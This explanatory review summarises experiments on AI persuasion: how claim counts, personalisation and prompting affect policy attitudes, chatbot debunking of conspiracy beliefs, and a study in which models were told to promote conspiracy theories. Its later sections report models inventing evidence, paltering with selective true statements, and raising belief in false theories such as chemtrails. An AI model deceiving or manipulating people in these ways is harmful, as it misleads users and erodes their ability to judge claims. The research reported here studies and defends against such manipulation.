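The effect of size was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because developers refine their models in different and undisclosed ways after the initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o show how much this later training can matter. They were thought to be equal in size, but the newer one was more persuasive by more than the 3.2 percentage points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

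The researchers had one model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted how persuasive each reply would be, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no clear gain.

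Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties the argument to the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views at length before arguing. These results cover only the models' use of the techniques, and human canvassers may use them better.

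Personalisation did surprisingly little, given the public worry about it. Hackenburg and colleagues put the persuadee's starting attitude and written reasons into the model's instructions. They also used such information, together with age, party and other details, to train models and select replies. The average gain was 0.43 pp (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), on top of 8.5 pp without personalisation, and no method gained more than 1 pp. This agrees with the corrected result of the timed debates with GPT-4, in which the benefit of personal data was uncertain. The experiments did not test richer data, such as someone's private messages or browsing history.

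In this project too, the researchers compared the averages for the eight instructions and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Because models received their instructions at random, this is better evidence than a comparison between persuaders who happened to make many claims and those who made few. However, an instruction to use evidence probably changes more than the number of claims.

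GPT-4o counted the claims. For 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers chose these messages to spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in an ordinary sample.

The estimate of 0.30 pp per claim predicts the effects of other changes poorly. Selecting replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 pp, but it rose by 2.3 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as support for their account because claims and persuasion rose together, but the gap suggests that most of the gain came from something else in the selected replies. For the limited AI of the later experiments, the estimate is too high. That AI made about 25 fewer claims, which should have lowered persuasion by 7.5 pp, but it fell by 4.2 pp. The later experiments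 used other models and issues, so the two figures need not match exactly, but the difference is what one would expect if an extra claim adds less when a conversation already contains many.

Across all the conditions tested in 2025, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion that the researchers could predict from the model, training, instructions and personalisation. Among commercial models, it explained 75 percent. Claims are probably a major cause of AI's persuasiveness, but much of the variation comes from something else.

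### Confident wording as a rival explanation

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* puts more weight on how sure the model sounds. The researchers measured the length and emotional tone of the chats from the quiz experiment, and counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely". They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's advantage over human persuaders each feature accounted for, multiplying how much more Claude used the feature by how strongly the feature was associated with success.

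When the researchers analysed all five features together, only maximizers made a statistically clear contribution, accounting for 1.4 points of the total advantage of 7.9. Length contributed an estimated 4.8 points, but with a margin of error from −1.4 to 10.9. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that length is not enough by itself. However, Claude wrote about 620 more words per quiz than the human persuaders did, so there were few long human chats to help separate the effect of length from the effect of talking to Claude. The margin could easily be that wide even if length mattered a great deal.

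Schoenegger and colleagues are cautious about their explanation. They counted words without looking at how the persuaders used them, and maximizers may be a proxy for some other habit of the models. DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive. The team also didn't count fact-checkable claims, so the quiz data can't show whether confidence matters more than the number of claims.

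The later experiments test the confidence explanation better, and their results count against it. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than its human opponents. Using fewer hedges might have made it sound more certain, but the AI's lead did not shrink when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for all three kinds of word.

Confidence may still matter in quizzes. One question was whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. Because the Shiamesh never existed, a persuader arguing for them has little evidence to cite and can offer little beyond a firm answer. A persuader debating housing policy has many more facts to cite.

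### How more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may move the persuadee a little, and these effects may add up. A longer list may also be more likely to include a claim that matters to the person reading it. Someone who doesn't care about journey times might change their mind about the bus lanes after learning that the air outside their child's school is cleaner. Or persuadees may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

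The logarithmic pattern suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones. A search for the one claim that fits a given person would produce that pattern. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being the right one, 12 claims include it 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹²) and 37 claims include it 85 percent of the time. About three times as many claims therefore less than double the chance.

The weak effect of personalisation is some evidence against this idea. If people differed greatly in which claim would convince them, a model that was given their reasons should have gained more than half a point. But choosing the right claim may matter little when a model makes 37 of them anyway.

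The follow-up some months later provides weak evidence that people were not just impressed by the number of claims. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The AI's effect did not fade noticeably faster than the human persuaders' effect, even though the AI made more claims. The AI kept 14 percent of its original effect and the humans kept 5 percent, but both remaining effects were too small to support a firm conclusion. An experiment could test this more directly by giving people the same number of claims and varying how strong or relevant they are.

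### More claims, less accurate

All three explanations could also apply to false claims that persuadees don't recognise as false. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. Persuadees therefore read roughly twice as many true claims, and about four times as many false ones, when the model was told to use facts and evidence.

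The same trade-off appeared when the researchers picked out the 500 conversations that they predicted would be the most persuasive.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among the open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same.

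The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not what persuades people. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it did not become more persuasive. This test is fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It also doesn't show how well a model persuades when told to use only true claims, which other researchers have tested with conspiracy beliefs.

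In the 2026 contests, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 against 0.89). With 13 conditions, that difference alone would not mean much. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated about equally strongly with persuasion, and with the persuadee's feeling of having learned a lot.

Persuadees also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so one accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other. The automated fact-checker makes mistakes, which would lower the measured correlation even if there were a real connection. Still, the models' accuracy varied widely enough that an attentive, well-informed reader could have noticed differences.

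Most people in a paid chat about policy have no way of noticing a false claim. A wrong figure for the cost of a housing scheme looks just like a right one, and few people will stop to look it up. Already knowing the answer helps. In the quiz experiment, people who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards. Knowledge gave only modest protection in the policy conversations, where the AI led human persuaders by 7.0 percentage points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

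## Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

Belief in conspiracy theories, which attribute an event to a secret plot by powerful actors, had a reputation for being harder to change with arguments than views about housing policy. Many psychologists explained the belief by the needs it satisfies. A theory about who planned a pandemic can make a frightening event seem orderly, give the believer a feeling of control, or set them apart from people who accept the official story. On this view, someone who needs a belief will find reasons to ignore the facts against it instead of giving it up, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

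In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the counterevidence wasn't good enough. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory and can list many details that seem to support it. A general leaflet against the theory leaves most of those details unanswered, and another believer will have a different list. A large language model can respond to whatever each person brings up. The researchers therefore tested whether a model could change believers' minds by debunking their conspiracy theory, meaning arguing against it.

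### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

In January 2024, the researchers recruited Americans through CloudResearch, a paid survey platform. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They then described, in their own words, a theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each participant's answers into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

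The researchers excluded people who described no real conspiracy theory, who rated their theory below 50, or who said the model had summarised it wrongly. They randomly assigned 60 percent of the rest to a debunking conversation. The other 40 percent, an active control group, talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

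In the debunking group, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the participant's theory, evidence and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. The model replied to the written evidence as the participant's opening message. The three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

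A second, larger experiment repeated the procedure without the 15 theories, in case reading them had suggested ideas to participants. The researchers also gave participants a definition of a conspiracy theory and asked whether they found any such theory compelling, instead of assuming they did.

### An argument about jet fuel

The chatbot responds to the specific evidence that believers offer. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of an article Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote for MIT Technology Review, gives an example about the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the best-known arguments about the attacks is that the hijacked planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center, because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel won't melt steel, but cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, according to which the fuel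 gets hot enough to reduce the steel's strength by more than half, easily enough for such towers to collapse.

The believer in this example is right about the physics but wrong in an unstated assumption, that a steel tower stands until its steel melts. The reply addresses that assumption directly. A general statement that investigators found no evidence of a plot would not have responded to the point about jet fuel, and the believer could reasonably have concluded that the other side had no answer. Few people arguing with a relative know how much strength steel loses in a fire.

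Some participants said they had never had such an answer before. One, who had been discussing the Illuminati, told the model that its response was the first that had made "real, logical, sense". The researchers chose that remark to illustrate people's appreciation, so it doesn't show how the typical participant felt.

### How far belief fell

The press usually reported the result as a fall of 20 percent, which is the relative fall in the debunking group alone.

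| As published in 2024 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall, debunking group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Relative fall, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Effect compared with control | 16.8 pp | 12.3 pp |
| Margin of error on the effect | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |

These figures imply that the average participant in the first experiment started at roughly 80 on the scale and finished in the mid-60s. In that experiment, 27.4 percent of the debunking group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

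Gianluca Demartini, a misinformation researcher at the University of Queensland who was not involved in the work, said in Undark's *Could AI Help Curb Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (2024) that this seemed to be the strongest intervention so far. The effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 in a meta-analysis of 273 earlier results on correcting conspiracy beliefs and related problems.

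Part of that gap arises because the experiments kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Their ratings varied less than they would in a general sample, which makes the standardized effects larger. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. If it were 25 points, as is typical in the policy experiments, the same changes in belief would give effects of about 0.67 and 0.49. Much of the earlier work also had a different aim, such as making people more resistant to theories they did not yet believe. Even so, 0.49 is three times the earlier average.

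The effect is close to the 12.9 percentage points by which AI initially moved attitudes to British policies in the 2026 contests. The models and questions differed, and someone who starts at 80 has plenty of room to move down, but the effect should still have been much smaller than on policy if conspiracy beliefs were unusually resistant to argument.

Belief also fell significantly for 11 of the 12 most common kinds of theory, including those about fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 pp) and the COVID-19 pandemic (11.8 pp). It fell by 11.0 pp in a separate sample from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention.

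### The correction

Some of the original numbers were wrong. After the article won a major prize, *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the journal's publisher, the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis, and a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public data.

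The screening problem is visible in the manuscript itself. Subtracting the listed exclusions from the 1,190 people who began the first experiment leaves 753, but the manuscript gives 774 as the number analysed.

In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected tables to the article's public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The original abstract counted 2,190 believers. The corrected count after screening is 2,094 (748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second), and the main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The correction also changes some details of method. For example, it uses ordinary standard errors, as the original code did, although the article had described standard errors that allow for uneven scatter in the data.

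The two main findings, a fall of about 20 percent in belief and an effect that lasted two months, are unchanged. Costello and colleagues told the journal that their corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. This is plausible, because removing about 4 percent of the participants is unlikely to change effects this large by much. Independent replications are more reassuring than the researchers' own check, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College have reproduced the results in two experiments, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

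### Two months later

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Belief in the debunked theory hardly changed between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with an estimated change of 0.03 points and a margin of error of a little over 2 points. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

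The AI's effect on policy attitudes, by contrast, had shrunk to 1.9 percentage points after about ten months. Nobody has measured the conspiracy effect for that long, so it may fade too. But it could also last longer, because someone who has learned that fire weakens steel has an answer ready the next time the subject comes up. People who change their minds about a housing policy will probably hear new arguments about housing before long.

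Costello and colleagues also found a smaller effect on theories that the conversation had not mentioned. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. After two months, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started. Most people believed only some of the 15, so the average had little room to fall. For the theories a person had believed at the start, belief immediately fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group.

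In the second experiment, people in the debunking group said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not clearly fall, though few had been willing to begin with. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants unfollowed anyone.

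### Whether the model told the truth

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from 11 example conversations, one for each main type of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. GPT-4o's accuracy was far lower in the 2025 policy experiments, at 62 percent, when researchers told it to use facts and evidence.

The two figures come from different models and different methods of checking. The conversations also covered well-documented subjects, on which a model's training data probably includes many careful rebuttals. The sample of 128 claims is small, so finding no false ones is compatible with an actual error rate of about 2 percent, or more if errors cluster within conversations.

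A debunking chatbot could also do harm by talking people out of something true. About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo had the same instructions to argue against these beliefs, but belief in them rose by 6.5 points. With so few people, the margin of error runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so this estimate alone can't show whether belief rose or fell. Costello and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the chatbot's effects on belief in true and false theories, which suggests that the model has trouble arguing against a well-documented fact.

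### Theories only a few days old

If the model succeeds by drawing on published rebuttals, it should struggle with events too recent to have any. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of this. The first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. The second took place about a week after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. The researchers preregistered the main analyses only for the second experiment.

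The Trump experiment had a full sample of 789 adults, 472 of whom held or leaned towards a conspiratorial view of the shooting. The Kirk experiment had 1,042 such people. Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first experiment and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second. A quarter discussed cats and dogs with the same model. The other quarter read a fact sheet of 15 checked statements about the shooting, with sources.

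| Effect of the conversation on belief in the person's own theory | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the chat about cats and dogs | −7.0 pp | −7.5 pp |
| Compared with the fact sheet | −5.6 pp | −6.5 pp |

The effects are about half the size of those for older theories, but still clear. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Cornell University described the chatbot as five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The multiple is large mainly because the fact sheet lowered belief by little more than 1 point in either experiment. The fact sheet also gave everyone the same 15 facts regardless of their reasons for believing, so the comparison can't show how much of the chatbot's advantage came from holding a conversation and how much from tailoring its answers.

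More people dropped out of the debunking conversations than out of the other groups. In the Trump experiment, 32 left partway through, compared with 3 in the chat about cats and dogs and none in the fact-sheet group. Costello, Rabb and colleagues assumed that the beliefs of those who left had not changed. Under the least favorable assumptions about who left, the Trump conversation's advantage over the fact sheet could have been due to chance.

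The two shootings also called for different arguments. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini relied less on facts than GPT-4 had with older theories. More often, it pointed out how little anyone yet knew, recommended reliable sources, or asked questions such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" More information was available about Kirk's killer, and the model's arguments in that case were much like those used against older theories. The similar effects suggest that a long list of claims isn't always necessary, at least when the believer doesn't have much evidence either. But the researchers did not vary the approach at random, so they can't say which kind of argument produced the effects.

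The risk of error is also higher for new events. Gemini was meant to correct false beliefs about Kirk's murder, but in 34 conversations it told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data predated the shooting.

In both experiments, the follow-up questions were about new events, not the belief that the model had argued against. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Participants who had been through the first debunking conversation had about half the control groups' odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. Halving the odds reduces the share of believers by less than half. If 50 percent of the control groups believed it, for example, about 32 percent of the debunking group would.

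The Kirk follow-up was larger but less encouraging. Of the original believers, 872 answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The debunking conversation made no measurable difference to their views of that event (−0.5 pp, with a margin of error from −3.3 to 2.4). General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 pp lower among those who had the debunking conversation than in the control groups, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for who had come back. The case for a lasting protective effect therefore depends mostly on the 270 people in the Trump follow-up.

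Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a different kind of test, because belief in them is tied to hostility towards a group. In a preregistered experiment, 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took part in one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced their belief. It also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones, which is more than one would expect from correcting a factual detail alone.

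### What the conversations did not change

Most people still believed their theory at the end. In the first experiment of 2024, nearly three quarters of the debunking group finished at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. This is a fair objection to headlines about a cure for conspiracy thinking, but a weaker one to the experiment itself, since eight minutes of argument would be unlikely to reverse most people's views on immigration either. Someone whose belief falls from 95 to 70 has started to doubt the theory, and may be less inclined to spread it or risk anything on it. But if the concern is what people do, such as refusing a vaccine, the number whose belief falls below some threshold may matter more than the average drop, and these experiments did not measure such decisions.

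The psychological needs may also remain. A person who adopted a theory because it gave them a feeling of control could stop believing the theory, still want the feeling, and turn to another theory for it. The spillover results are some evidence against this, because belief in other theories also fell and was still lower two months later. But the researchers did not measure the needs themselves, and they acknowledge that their results don't rule out a role for needs in forming and maintaining conspiracy beliefs.

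Conspiracy beliefs that matter more to people are apparently harder to shift, which gives the needs view some support. Among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only 5.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4. But the same pattern would appear if people had simply collected more evidence for the beliefs they cared about. The experiments do contradict the stronger claim that needs make such beliefs immune to facts.

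Many of the participants may also not have been committed believers in the ordinary sense. In the first experiment, 72 percent of the people who completed the opening questions qualified as believers, and in the second, 65 percent described a conspiracy theory they believed. A definition this broad includes many people with only a mild suspicion about the Kennedy assassination. Among the tenth of participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general, the researchers found an effect of 9.1 percentage points. But they had no sample of people who attend meetings or run channels about their theory, and they say the method might not work on such people.

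People with less trust in AI and in institutions changed their minds less. But the effect was still roughly 10 percentage points among those with minimal trust in AI, according to a statistical model the researchers fitted afterwards.

Outside a paid study, believers would first have to agree to talk to the chatbot, and Costello and colleagues think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would. Their public version, DebunkBot, had drawn more than 100,000 visitors by 2025 without advertising, according to Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*. That shows interest, but a visitor might just as well be a teacher, a journalist, or someone looking for arguments to use on a relative.

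The researchers suggest bringing the arguments to believers instead, for example by showing a tailored AI summary when someone searches for a conspiracy theory, or by having AI accounts reply to people who post about one. These approaches may not work as well, because the experiments tested people who had just spent several minutes writing down what they believed and why, which someone scrolling past an unwanted reply has not done. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same method can also spread false beliefs.

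### The missing human debunker

None of these experiments tested whether AI is better than people at debunking conspiracy theories. Their comparison groups chatted about something else or read a fact sheet, and no human tried to talk anyone out of a theory. The idea that AI is better is inferred from the weak results of earlier corrections and from AI having out-persuaded debaters and canvassers on policy.

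The inference is reasonable but incomplete. If believers choose the subject, a debunker has to be ready for anything from the moon landings to the price of insulin, and no person knows that much. But debaters in the policy contests still lost even though they could research their issues in advance.

But the AI's advantage may simply be that it can supply more information. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that only an instruction to argue without facts and reasoning substantially weakened the effect, and they suggest that people might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations also remained effective when participants thought a human expert was writing, although an AI still wrote the replies. A direct test would give human debunkers the same model as a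 research assistant and let them write the replies. It could also include the believer's friends and relatives, who usually know less about the technical evidence than GPT-4 Turbo but may be able to raise the subject again later.

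## Talking people into conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot that can rebut the jet fuel argument could presumably also make it. The debunking researchers tested this with a larger team that included FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their January 2026 paper reported three experiments on 2,724 Americans. In July, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) slightly revised those results and added a fourth experiment with newer models in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

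True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and earlier research suggests that strong arguments move people more than weak ones, so there was reason to expect the truth to have an advantage. But the people being persuaded in the policy experiments had been poor at noticing false claims, and a persuader who is free to lie can invent supporting evidence.

### Why the participants were undecided

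Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average rating in the first experiment was 55. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that promoted the theory, which the paper calls "bunking", or to one that debunked it. In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence whether it was promoting the theory or debunking it.

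Using undecided people makes the comparison fair. If the researchers had tested debunking on believers and promotion on sceptics, the two groups would have differed in many psychological traits as well as in which chatbot they talked to. Undecided people can also shift in either direction, whereas someone who starts at 95 can hardly become more convinced.

However, the results do not apply directly to people with firm views. The debunking results are somewhat reassuring, because the effect on undecided people was close to the effect on believers in the 2024 experiments. There is no comparable second test of promotion. A sceptic who rates the flat-earth theory at 3 has probably heard the usual arguments already, and may stop trusting a chatbot that endorses them. A committed believer might become more willing to act, which these experiments did not measure.

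The study had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. The lack of one has little bearing on whether promotion works, but matters slightly more when comparing the strength of promotion and debunking. If ratings would have fallen by 1 point anyway when people were asked a second time, the real effect of promotion would be 1 point larger than measured and the real effect of debunking 1 point smaller.

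### About as effective as debunking

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first experiment, promotion moved belief 1.5 points further than debunking, with a margin of error from 1.0 point less to 4.0 points more. Neither was clearly more effective, though a modest difference is possible. An automated fact-checker classified 91 percent of the participants' theories as false and 2 percent as true, so promotion mostly meant strengthening false beliefs.

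The second experiment used GPT-4o with OpenAI's normal safeguards, which made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, as did the version without safeguards. Participants also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's.

One participant in that experiment suspected the government of releasing chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, four times the average rise.

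In the first experiment, debunking produced large shifts more often than promotion did. It moved 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for promotion, which more often produced small changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to mostly abandon theirs. They think this may be an advantage for truth.

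The scale may explain part of the difference. The average starting point was 55, which left 45 points of room to rise and 55 to fall. Anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points. A comparison limited to people who started at 50 would be fairer.

Across all four experiments, how much people's beliefs changed depended on the theory. The gap between promotion and debunking was 39 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, and 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base featured in many alien stories. Political identity, religiosity and age were not reliably linked to how easily people's beliefs changed.

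### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence". The share of false claims in conversations promoting conspiracy beliefs fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Debunking remained about as effective, but the effect of promotion fell by more than 60 percent.

Refusals explain some of the loss. In 14.8 percent of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it had often switched to presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

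Promotion was also weaker when the model complied, at about 64 percent of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points instead of 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to refusals, but judging by their own figures, weaker persuasion seems to be the slightly larger cause. It accounts for 4.3 points of the reduction, and refusals account for the remaining 3.0.

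The model may have refused to promote the least plausible theories, which would make the remaining promotion conversations a poor match for the debunking ones. To check this, the researchers generated the opposite opening reply for every conversation and kept only those in which the model would have argued either side. Promotion was still 3.1 points weaker than debunking, but the margin of error (0.1 to 6.1) barely excludes zero.

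In the policy experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated about equally strongly with persuasion. The effect of the accuracy instruction suggests a limit to that finding. Conversations in the second and third experiments contained nearly the same number of relevant, checkable claims (12.6 and 12.0 on average), yet promotion was much weaker in the third. This is probably because a false theory has few true facts in its favour, so a model that can't invent facts has to use weaker claims. A housing policy usually has plenty of true facts on both sides. However, the averages combine promotion and debunking, so they could hide a drop in the number of claims that supported the theories.

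Participants were randomly assigned to promotion or debunking within each experiment, but the experiments with and without the accuracy instruction used separately recruited groups. This also weakens the comparison, though a difference this large is unlikely to come from recruitment alone. Costello and colleagues describe the instruction as a proof of concept, and anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out.

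### Misleading with true statements

With the accuracy instruction, promotion still raised belief by 4.6 points. The researchers attribute this to paltering, or misleading someone with true statements.

To take an invented example, a chatbot arguing that chemtrails are real might tell a user that the US Army sprayed a chemical over St Louis in the 1950s and 1960s without telling residents what it was, that aircraft still release particles into clouds to make rain, and that the trails behind some jets last for hours. All three statements are true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. But the chatbot leaves out that the trails behind airliners are mostly ice, formed from water vapour in the exhaust, and last longer when the air is cold and humid. The Army's tests are also no evidence about passenger flights today.

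In the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. These rises are close to the overall averages, so promotion apparently did not depend on many lies. But nobody randomly assigned conversations to be accurate. Theories with some basis in fact would give the model more true claims to make and might also be easier to believe. A conversation with high average accuracy could also include one decisive false claim.

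### A correction straight afterwards

After the promoting conversation and the second rating, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and started another conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10.

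These conditions were about as favourable to a correction as possible. The correction came immediately, before the participant had repeated the theory to anyone or looked for more evidence. The correcting model had access to the whole earlier conversation, so it could answthe specific claims made there. The participant also learned that the first chatbot had been deceptive, which is a reason to discard everything it wrote, including the true parts. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would not be told this, and might come across a general article on the subject weeks later, if at all.

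The announcement also made a demand effect more likely, because participants could see which answer the researchers considered correct. Participants who went through promotion and then correction ended only about 6 points below their starting belief, compared with about 12 points for those who had only the debunking conversation.

### The same test on newer models

Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, which is old for this field, the fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four later models. Each model kept its normal safeguards but was allowed to invent evidence.

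| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini all had larger effects than GPT-4o, including when debunking, where they lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. However, their participants came from a separate sample. Claude was somewhat better at promoting conspiracy beliefs than debunking them, and Gemini was better at debunking, so the newer models weren't consistently better at debunking either.

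Of the three models that usually complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but false claims did not seem to increase persuasion in the policy experiments either.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief in the theory fell slightly more than it had when GPT-4o was told to debunk it. A widely used model can therefore resist this kind of request without an added instruction to be accurate, but the other three developers' models show that this was not standard in early 2026.

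In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts, for ethical reasons. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. It raised the share who would post in support by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and made no clear difference with Gemini.

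Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This caution could limit how far a promoted theory spreads. But participants may also have been reluctant to tell researchers that they would post a conspiracy theory. And a private belief can influence a vote or a medical decision even if the person never posts about it.

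### How chatbots answer ordinary questions

In all these experiments, someone had instructed the model to take a side. Most people who ask a chatbot about chemtrails give it no such instruction, so its default behavior is what matters for them.

For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology posed as a "casually curious" user who had heard about a conspiracy theory and wanted to know more. In November 2024, they asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and two modes of Grok-2 Mini about nine theories. Some questions were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

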